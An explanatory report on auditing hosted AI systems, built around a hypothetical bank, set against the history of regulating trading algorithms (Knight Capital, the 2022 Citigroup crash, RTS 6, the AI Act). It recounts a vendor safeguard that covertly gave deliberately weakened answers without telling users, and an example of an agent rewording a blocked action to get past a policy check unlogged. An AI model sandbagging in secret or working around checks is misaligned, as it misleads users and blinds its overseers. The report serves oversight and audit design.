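# Auditing hosted AI systems that outsiders cannot inspect: testing, logging, record-keeping and shutdown rules

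## What is hidden when an AI system runs on a vendor's servers?

A hosted AI system runs on the computers of the company that sells it, called the vendor. Customers use the system over a network and never hold the model itself, which is the very large set of learned numbers that turns an input into an output. A firm that uses the system in its own business, such as a bank, is called the deployer. Hosting spares the deployer the cost of running the model, but the deployer, and anyone who wants to check what it does with AI, may see only the model's inputs and outputs.

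Auditing a hosted AI system means checking it against the law, a contract or the vendor's own claims. Financial supervisors faced a similar problem when firms began to trade by algorithm, and they relied largely on four tools that regulators and companies now apply to AI. Testing before deployment means running the system on chosen cases before it handles real ones. Logging and record-keeping mean that the system writes a time-stamped record of events as it runs and somebody keeps it. Limits on actions automatically block certain steps, such as an order above a set size. An emergency stop lets a person cancel pending actions and halt the system at once. All four can help even when nobody outside can read the system, but how much they help depends on what is hidden and why.

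### A bank and its vendor

A hypothetical European bank buys access to one vendor's hosted system for two jobs. The first is placing clients' share orders. When a client wants to sell 20,000 shares by the close of trading, the system sets the size, price and timing of each order, and the bank's own trading software sends the orders to the exchange. The second job is scoring loan applicants. The system reads each application and returns a number, and the bank bases its lending decision largely on that number. The features of the vendor's system come from real products.

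Three other parties have an interest in how the system behaves. The supervisor is the public authority that checks whether the bank follows the rules. The independent auditor examines the system and has no stake in the result. The affected person is the client whose shares sold badly or the applicant the bank turned down, and usually sees only the outcome.

The bank sees more than its applicants do, though perhaps less than one would expect of the firm that makes the decision. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that a financial firm that buys existing AI has less influence over the design than one that commissions its own, and may not get the model's code. Many such firms still have a regulatory duty to secure access to data for themselves and their regulators.

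### The path of one request

Each of the bank's requests passes through five components inside the system: a router, a planner, a sub-agent, a tool and an output filter.

The router picks the model for each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model according to the type and complexity of the conversation. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as users switching models, and smaller models took over once a user reached a usage limit. With such a router, two identical loan applications sent a week apart could reach different models, and the bank can know which one answered only if the vendor reports it. Some vendors report this. When a safety classifier on one of its models declines a request, Anthropic can retry the request on another model within the same call. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the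 British AI Security Institute's testing software, says the software records which model served each answer.

The planner then divides the task among sub-agents, which are further runs of a model, each with its own instructions and working memory. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for its GPT-5.6 models says that sub-agents can create their own sub-agents, with no fixed limit on depth or total number. OpenAI gives every agent additional instructions that the customer cannot edit or remove. The customer can see which agent wrote to which, but the message itself is encrypted. A newer interface, described in a guide for GPT-6 Astra also titled *Multi-agent*, lets the customer see more. Its live feed "does not provide a full conversation transcript", but the customer can inspect each sub-agent's saved history afterwards. A deployer can therefore see more in one product than in another from the same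 vendor.

A sub-agent may call a tool, such as a market-data lookup for the share order or an income calculator for the loan. What the bank can see of this step depends on where the tool runs. If it runs on the bank's own computers, the bank receives the call, executes it and sends back the result, so it can keep a complete record. If it runs on the vendor's side, the bank sees only what the vendor chooses to report. Finally, the output filter checks the draft answer and may let it through, block it or replace it.

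Much of the text the models write never reaches the bank. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide explains that customers pay for "reasoning tokens", the word fragments a model generates while working towards an answer, but cannot read them. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. A customer can ask for a summary of the reasoning, except in the GPT-5.6 multi-agent mode.

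How much is hidden depends largely on who runs the coordinating software, not on the use of a language model as such. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, trace a typical request through eight stages. In their diagram, client software coordinates the request by looking up the available tools, prompting the model, running the tools the model selects, assembling the final prompt and delivering the answer. A bank that ran this client itself would see most of those stages because its own software would carry them out. When the vendor hosts the coordination as well, those stages move to the vendor's servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping audit trails coherent across agents to whoever operates the coordinating layer, so under its approach that responsibility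 moves to the vendor too.

### Three kinds of opacity

People often use "black box" to describe three different problems: computation that nobody can interpret, information that the vendor keeps secret, and events that nobody recorded.

Even if the vendor published everything, the model's computation would be unreadable. An engineer who could see every number in the model could not tell why one applicant scored 612 and another 640, because the score comes from billions of unlabeled arithmetic operations. Interpretability research recovers parts of the explanation, but most of that research requires access to the model's internals. Without an explanation, one can still test how the system behaves and limit what it may do. But Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to build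 a complete understanding of a system from inputs and outputs alone.

Vendors have the information that outsiders cannot see, and they choose to withhold it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*: raw traces are noisy, they would reveal the vendor's methods, and the vendor wants to be free to change its back end.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard against requests about building cutting-edge AI models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model still answered such requests, but gave deliberately weakened answers without notifying the user. The methods included modifying the prompt and steering the model's internal activity, according to the passage of Anthropic's safety document that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard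 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologised and made the safeguard visible, so that flagged requests openly go to a different model. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner.

The safeguard was rare and had nothing to do with lending. Users found out about it because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document. That disclosure matters for auditing because somebody sending test questions would have received a poor answer and had little way to tell whether the model was weak or the safeguard had weakened it. More generally, Casper and colleagues explain that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study a filter separately from the rest of the system. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure,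 through contract terms, legal duties or an auditor who works under a confidentiality agreement.

A vendor may also have nothing to disclose, because the relevant events were never recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent retried with new wording and that a human approved the second attempt. An auditor reading the log cannot tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked around the policy. An audit of a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval" can find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable. If the log's format has no field for approvals, the question will be undecidable however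 many events the system logs.

Nian and colleagues find that existing tools often omit or poorly record retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-offs between agents. Their own measurements come from six open-source projects, so they do not show how common these gaps are in commercial hosted systems. These gaps matter most for failures that arise between components rather than within one.

Only recording events as they happen fully solves this. Recording need not be slow. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action before execution and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The options for reconstructing events afterwards are poor. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a faint statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor who holds the keys can later work out which agent wrote which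 part of the final text. However, the agents have to add the signal as they write, and the method recovers the order of authors in the finished text, which may differ from the messages the agents exchanged.

If a rejected loan applicant sued and a court ordered the vendor to hand over everything it has, the secrecy would end. The model's arithmetic would still be unintelligible, and there would still be no record of a retry that nobody logged.

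### Levels of access

How much an auditor can learn depends on the access the vendor gives, which is usually described in terms from Casper and colleagues. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model and retrain it to see what changes. "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, training data, deployment details, the results of the vendor's own tests, and technical help from the people who built the system. For the bank's five components, outside-the-box access may well be more useful than the model's weights, which contain no information about how the router chooses or when the filter blocks.

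In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. They combine the first two into three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. They designed the scheme for testing whether the most advanced models have dangerous abilities, so an auditor of loan scores would have to adapt it. The separation helps there too, because full access for two days may be less useful than partial access for a month.

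*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum any audit needs, arguing that queries are easy to repeat and that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Those results describe the system only as it was when the auditor queried it. If the vendor keeps retraining the router, or a smaller model takes over at a usage limit, the system that scores an applicant may differ from the one that passed the audit days earlier. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

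### Two sets of rules

The bank's two uses of the system fall under different laws. Share orders come under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. The European Securities and Markets Authority, or ESMA (2026), issued a briefing on algorithmic trading in February 2026 to make supervision more consistent across the EU, and it touches on the use of AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders; routing an order to a trading venue does not count. ESMA reads the definition broadly. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading still meets the definition when humans are involved, as long as an algorithm sets any such parameter. The bank would therefore still be trading algorithmically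 even if a trader approved every order by hand, and it might not realise this. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports ESMA's concern that firms overlook their own use of algorithms when these are inside a supplier's system.

Loan scoring comes under the EU AI Act, which generally classes AI that evaluates an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to EIMF's *EU AI Act* guide. The guide explains that a bank using somebody else's system is typically a deployer, while a bank that builds its own may be both deployer and "provider", the Act's term for the developer. The boundaries of the high-risk class are still unsettled for banks, and William Fry's *High-Risk AI In Financial Services* (2026) expects the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification to have significant implications for creditworthiness assessment. The duties for these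 high-risk systems begin in December 2027. Other duties already apply, and banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking* reports that Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, now checks banks for prohibited AI practices and for whether people can tell that they are dealing with a chatbot.

The same router and planner on the vendor's servers handle both a bank's share orders and its loan applications. If the vendor retrains the router, it may alter a trading algorithm under MiFID II and a credit-scoring system under the AI Act at once, without the bank or either supervisor seeing any change.

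## How did finance come to regulate trading algorithms it could not read, and how well has it worked?

When trading moved onto computers, financial supervisors could see a firm's orders arrive at the exchange but not the program that produced them. Regulators in the United States and Europe mostly required firms to put automatic limits on their orders, and held them responsible for the result, rather than examining the programs. Those limits have since stopped some enormous mistakes. In the best-documented failures, the firm had either never installed the relevant limit or had set it too loosely to help.

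### From the 2010 crash to the Market Access Rule

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, then regained much of the loss within about twenty minutes. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint account that September. A large investor had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, and to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster as the price fell. An automatic five-second trading pause at the futures exchange stopped the fall there.

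People still dispute how much that one order contributed. The case shows a limit of inspecting code, because the algorithm followed its instructions. An inspector who read it a week earlier would have found a simple rule and had to guess how everyone else's programs would react to it.

The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which concerns limits on orders, in January 2010, before the crash, and adopted it that November. It applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders straight to an exchange, for themselves or for customers, and the SEC can enforce it without seeing an algorithm. According to the SEC's 2013 enforcement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, these firms must have controls that block orders once they would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like errors because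 of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates. Each firm must describe these controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The firm must also keep the controls under its direct and exclusive authority, with a narrow exception for certain other brokers.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, took a large "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent.

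The fault that ruined Knight dated from 2003, when the firm stopped using a SMARS feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, an on-off marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copying the new code onto eight servers missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

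From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and to the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When customers' orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server, they set off Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its counter no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but SMARS never received that information. Knight's engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

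In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

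The main provisions of the Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for a year, and Knight believed it complied. Its first review had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Most of the checks on orders took place before the orders reached the router. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm's main risk screen showed positions only after trades were made, did not display the limits, and lagged when volume was high. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

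Knight owned SMARS and could read every line of its code. The SEC thought the loss could have been prevented by a second person checking the installation or by a procedure for acting on the emails, both fairly mundane measures. It also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. That comparison requires no knowledge of the code, so a bank could make it for a system that a vendor runs.

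### The dispute over source code

In December 2015 the CFTC asked for more than the SEC had when it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). The rule would have required limits on orders at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. It would also have required automated trading firms to keep a "source code repository" and open it to inspection under the ordinary rules for business records. The original text would have let CFTC staff obtain the code without the commissioners' approval, according to JD Supra.

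Firms objected above all that the CFTC could obtain their source code without a subpoena. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) describes source code as usually an automated trader's most valuable asset, and notes that a firm can challenge a subpoena. The CFTC partly conceded in its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), which would let it get code only through a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners would have to approve. The agency added that it had never meant to collect everybody's code routinely and that critics may have misunderstood it. Walt Lukken, head of the futures industry association FIA, still complained in Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns* that the commission had ignored a widely held view that access should require a subpoena.

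The revision also dealt with a problem that hosted AI now raises again. Some trading firms used other companies' algorithms and told the CFTC that they could not meet its requirements for them. WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016) describes a compromise that let such a firm obtain a certification from the supplier and carry out due diligence on its accuracy. A commissioner called this process unworkable in a statement published by the CFTC. The rule never took effect, so the process was never tested.

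The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal on 25 June 2020, as Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020) reports. The vote was three to two. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the agency specifically rejected making firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the proposal would also have frozen in place a list of controls drawn up in 2015.

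The CFTC replaced it with three principles for exchanges, which it proposed the same day and adopted that December. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. It must also apply risk controls to all electronic orders and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who supported the change, believed that all the exchanges already had such rules and controls. If he was right, the new principles probably made little difference to safety when they took effect.

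The SEC adopted its limits on orders five years before the CFTC asked for code, and Regulation AT would have combined limits with access to code, so controlling behaviour was not a fallback for regulators who had failed to get the code. The CFTC could subpoena code before 2015 and still can. It sought, but failed to get, easier access that would not give a firm the chance to challenge the demand first.

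The claim also leaves out the people inside trading firms who understand the algorithms. EU rules require a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work, and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know them in detail. Regulators could concentrate on how the algorithms behaved partly because somebody at the firm could usually read the code. When a bank uses a hosted AI system, the people who know the system in detail work for the vendor.

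### How pre-trade controls work

The EU's detailed requirements are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, which supplements MiFID II. It begins with organisational rules on who approves an algorithm, what staff must know, and who answers for software the firm buys. It then covers testing before deployment, a yearly self-assessment and the review of changes. The next part covers live trading, including emergency order cancellation, surveillance for market manipulation, pre-trade controls and real-time monitoring. Later chapters deal with firms that let clients trade through their connection to an exchange, firms that clear trades for others, and the records high-frequency traders must keep.

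A pre-trade control is an automatic check on an order before it reaches the market. It examines the order, not the reasoning behind it, so it works the same way whether a person, a formula or a language model chose the price. Suppose the bank's client is selling 20,000 shares at about €50 each, an order worth about €1 million. The bank can put the controls in its own trading software and choose the limits.

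A price collar blocks orders priced too far from a reference price. With a 5% collar, the bank's software would block any offer to sell the shares below €47.50. A maximum order value of €2 million would stop the order if the hosted system added a zero and tried to sell 200,000 shares for €10 million. A maximum order volume, which limits the number of shares, catches errors that a value limit would miss. If the shares cost 50 cents each, the same error would produce an order worth only €100,000, far below the value limit.

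Message limits cap how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm can send, so a program stuck in a loop cannot flood the exchange. RTS 6 also requires a throttle that switches the trading system off after a strategy has run a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Splitting an order can defeat a limit on size. If the hosted system divides the client's 20,000 shares into 40 orders of 500, each one is small enough to pass. If the program then failed to stop, the next 360 orders would pass too. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore tells firms to apply limits to the parent order as well as to each child order. Firms should also check the running total of the child orders against the parent, which Knight's router did not do in 2012.

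ESMA also distinguishes between hard and soft blocks. A hard block stops any order over the limit, and the trader cannot avoid it by changing the limit or splitting the order. The firm can change the limit only through a review that involves its risk management and compliance functions. ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader or the trading desk can override it. RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only after risk management verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

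A soft block has a lower threshold than a hard block, and it warns the trader and the monitoring staff but lets the trader go ahead. ESMA recommends that going ahead should take some effort, such as retyping the order details, and that monitoring staff should look for unusual trading after repeated soft blocks. Firms that trade algorithmically must have hard blocks, but ESMA only "strongly" recommends soft ones, in a briefing that is not binding.

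The limits are hard to set because a tight one interrupts legitimate business on busy days, while a loose one stops only the worst mistakes. ESMA expects firms to justify their limits with quantitative data, test the controls before using them and revise the settings as markets change. It also asks firms to consider the risks of trading signals that come from AI, including generative AI.

Even a well-set limit only catches orders that look abnormal. If the hosted system sells the client's shares at a bad time but at an ordinary price and size, all of these controls will let the order through. They would help the bank's loan applicants even less, because a wrong credit score usually falls within the same range as a right one.

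### The crash of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, European share prices dropped suddenly in what became known as the Nordic flash crash. The fall coincided with mistaken sell orders from Citigroup's London broker. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later reconstructed the morning's events almost minute by minute.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The order system treated this as 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,684, and built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size in only one field, which showed minus 58 million because an external data feed was down and the system had used a price of minus 1. The trader was expecting to see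 58 million and carried on.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard and soft blocks were mixed together in the list. The trader overrode all the soft ones at once without reading to the end. What each control did is clear from the FCA's account:

| Control | Setting | Effect on the mistaken basket |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on each order | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
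| Soft blocks on each order | $50 million, or 30% of the stock's average daily volume | Trader overrode them |
| Soft block on the whole basket | $100 million | Triggered, but could not display the basket's value; trader overrode it |
| Hard block on the whole basket | None in London; $4 billion in New York | Absent |
| Final confirmation | Displayed a total of about $196 billion | Trader clicked "OK" |
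| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Missing data and closed markets | Rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Four controls during trading | Included a suspension if a stock's price moved 15% | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | Orders above $25 million | Produced 284 alerts, which the desk on duty did not escalate |

The controls that worked stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, roughly 24 times what the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. The trader had chosen, as a trading decision rather than a safeguard, an execution method that spread the sales over the rest of the day, which probably limited the damage.

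Human monitoring worked badly. One team was covering for colleagues on leave and did not connect the falling market with Citigroup's own orders. Another team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem at 09:31, 21 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The trader had noticed an odd position on a different screen and needed several attempts to cancel.

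The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled everything before any order reached the trading algorithm. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, and London got one eleven days after the crash. Citigroup also had a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved 5%, but it raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020 because of the volatility at the start of the pandemic, then did not review it for two years. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

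According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), supervisors raised concerns about Citigroup's controls from 2018 onwards, and internal reports in 2020 found that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks in its European share trading. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, without checking how an order moved through several of them. The two regulators fined the firm a combined £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England. Such cases are rare. 11KBW (2024) notes that this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

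### Counting crashes that did not happen

The 2022 crash led ESMA to look beyond one firm, and in January 2024 it began a joint exercise with national supervisors on the use of pre-trade controls across the EU. The supervisors examined how firms set their limits, used hard and soft blocks, monitored the controls, and managed them when outsourcing trading to countries outside the EU (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls*, 2024).

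In a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025), ESMA found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". Neither that statement nor the 2026 briefing gives the number of firms that fell short or identifies the controls on which they did. The exercise is therefore good evidence that the controls are common, but it provides little evidence of how well they work.

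Better evidence would be hard to get, because when a block stops a bad order, the market does not move and no regulator publishes a notice. The cases that outsiders can study are therefore nearly all failures, which could make the controls look worse than they are. A year with few incidents may not show that the controls work either, since markets may have been calm. The Citigroup case is unusually informative because the controls failed only partly, and the FCA published both what they stopped and what they missed.

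Firms have private records of the orders they block, and ESMA now expects them to count how often each control triggers. The counts can reveal a limit so loose that no order ever reaches it. They do not measure how many crashes the controls prevented, because many blocked orders would have done little harm and a firm can raise the count just by tightening the limit.

A count of zero is also hard to interpret, as an earlier failure at Citigroup shows. In January 2021 the firm switched off a redundant check in its order router, and a software bug disabled three other controls along with it, including one that blocked duplicate orders. That May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring teams had received no alert because the bug had disabled the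 control that should have sent it.

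## What can testing before deployment show about a hosted system?

Pre-trade controls act on an order after the algorithm has produced it. EU law also requires trading firms to test an algorithm before it sends a real order, and the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI to assess their systems before selling them. A test result is evidence only about the version tested, and the vendor may change the system later.

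### What trading firms must test

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must set out how it will develop and test the algorithm. Under RTS 6, which the UK publishes as *General organisational requirements*, the firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also comply with the exchange's rules, keep working in stressed markets and let the firm switch it off when necessary. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must also record each material change to the software, including when it happened, who made it and who approved it. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) contains the same testing duties for UK firms. Supervisors judge compliance from the firm's documents, so ESMA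 expects firms to keep them comprehensive and up to date.

A firm must do most of its testing outside the "production environment", meaning the software, hardware and data it uses for real trading. It may use a test environment provided by an exchange or vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. The bank would probably have to use its vendor's test environment, and the results would be useful only if the router, models and filter there matched those serving live customers. Even a good test environment would not have protected Knight Capital, because testing a correctly installed machine could not have shown that one live server lacked the new code.

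Conformance testing checks that an algorithm interacts as intended with the exchange's matching logic (the rules for pairing buyers with sellers) and correctly processes the data the exchange sends. A firm must do this testing when it joins an exchange, before it deploys or materially updates an algorithm, and after the exchange materially changes its own systems. The bank might check that an order to sell 500 shares at €49 or more reaches the exchange unchanged, and that after the exchange reports a sale of 200 shares, the system records that 300 remain to be sold. These tests do not assess whether the algorithm chooses a good time to sell.

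RTS 6 partly allows for faults that the tests miss. Before launch, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the number of exchanges it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build up. The bank might start with ten large companies' shares on one exchange and widen the limits after a month without problems.

The firm stress-tests its systems once a year. It checks that they can cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it handled in the previous six months. If its peak was 1,000 messages a minute, it would test at 2,000. ESMA accepts that the volume test is harder, because it covers everything from creating an order to processing the completed trade, and asks only for reasonable assurance.

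After six calm months, twice the peak may not be very much. Hosting adds a problem that the rule was probably not written to address. The bank shares the vendor's servers with other customers, and in a market panic they may all send far more requests at once. In a test, the bank can double only its own traffic. If the extra traffic pushes the bank past a usage limit, a smaller model may start answering, and the bank would then be testing a different system.

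### Which changes call for a new test

A firm must test again after a material change, but RTS 6 does not define "material change". ESMA's 2026 briefing defines it as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. The briefing also lists six types of change after which it would be good practice to consider retesting. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent for each in the bank's hosted system.

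| Type of change | ESMA's examples | Possible equivalent for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | A new way of setting price, timing or quantity | New instructions for the planner |
| Execution behaviour | Different order types, order splitting or routing | A sub-agent that splits sales into smaller orders |
| Scope | New instruments, exchanges or asset classes | Trading bonds as well as shares |
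| Risk controls | New thresholds, alerts or emergency-stop logic | An output filter that blocks fewer answers |
| External dependencies | A new supplier, data feed or access arrangement | A different market-data tool |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retrained or modified machine learning | A retrained router |

The bank controls only one of these six equivalents, the decision whether to trade bonds. The vendor can make the other five changes on its own servers, and the bank cannot record, approve or test a change it does not know about. ESMA expects outsourcing contracts to let the firm review the vendor's testing documents, which would help if those documents also covered updates made after the contract began.

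ESMA also warns, about both testing in general and AI in particular, that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the vendor retrains part of the system every week, each retraining makes the average order 1% larger, and the bank retests only after a change of more than 5%. No weekly change would trigger a test, but after a year the average order would be about 68% larger. The bank could catch this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested, rather than with the previous week's. It can do this from outside by sending the same set of requests at regular intervals.

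### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, a procedure called conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that most of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, follow a version called internal control, which involves no outside body. Loan scoring follows this version. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. The documentation should include test results, but the provider chooses and runs the tests, and nobody independent has to test the system.

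The exception within Annex III is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces. A provider of a biometric system must use a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has designated, unless it has fully applied recognised technical standards, in which case it may choose internal control instead. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product, which may also involve an outside body. The European Commission can require outside assessment for the other Annex III uses, including loan scoring, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

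A European Parliament resolution identifies two high-risk uses of AI in financial services: credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that credit scoring has an exception for detecting fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a system that scores people for a mortgage as high-risk, but not one that values only the house or one that watches for signs of default after the bank has made the loan. Systems for lending to clients against their shares are also not high-risk, because the Commission does not regard such lending as an essential service. These examples reflect draft guidelines, which Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* describes as non-binding, although national authorities are expected to follow them.

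Algorithmic trading is not on the list of high-risk uses, though ESMA notes that the list is reviewed every year. The bank therefore does not need a conformity assessment for its share orders, but it will need one for its loan scores.

The provider performs that assessment, and who counts as the provider depends on what the vendor sells. If the vendor sells a loan-scoring product, it is normally the provider. If it sells a general-purpose system that the bank turns into a loan scorer, the bank can become the provider and have to assess a system it cannot inspect. In that situation, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, requires the vendor to help, including with technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing (Council of the EU, 2026). However, the vendor has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers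 may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The vendor's terms could therefore leave the bank with nothing to base its assessment on, or force it to find another supplier.

The Omnibus also postponed the whole procedure. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including loan scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU product-safety law. According to the Council of the EU text, the delay was made because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

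Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. A loan scorer that a vendor launches in 2027 might therefore never need an assessment. The exemption makes sense for a product whose design stays fixed, but a hosted system may change every few weeks, and its vendor would have a reason to describe each change as minor.

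A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", but if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as one. ESMA lists any retraining as a reason to consider new tests. Retraining the same router could therefore prompt new tests of the bank's share orders without requiring a new assessment of its loan scores.

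### How gambling regulators check the installed copy

Regulators of gambling machines go further than either set of rules. In Nevada and many other places, a manufacturer submits a new slot machine's software to a laboratory, which examines the code and checks that the game pays out as designed. The laboratory or regulator then records a fingerprint of the approved version, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing even one character of the program produces a different string. An inspector can later calculate the fingerprint of the software inside a casino's machine and compare it with the approved one. If they match, the laboratory's results apply to that machine.

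The method depends on honest inspectors. In the 1990s an employee of Nevada's gaming regulator, whose job was to look for weaknesses in gambling software, secretly altered slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular pattern. Still, the fingerprint links the laboratory's test to the machine on the casino floor, and the bank has no equivalent.

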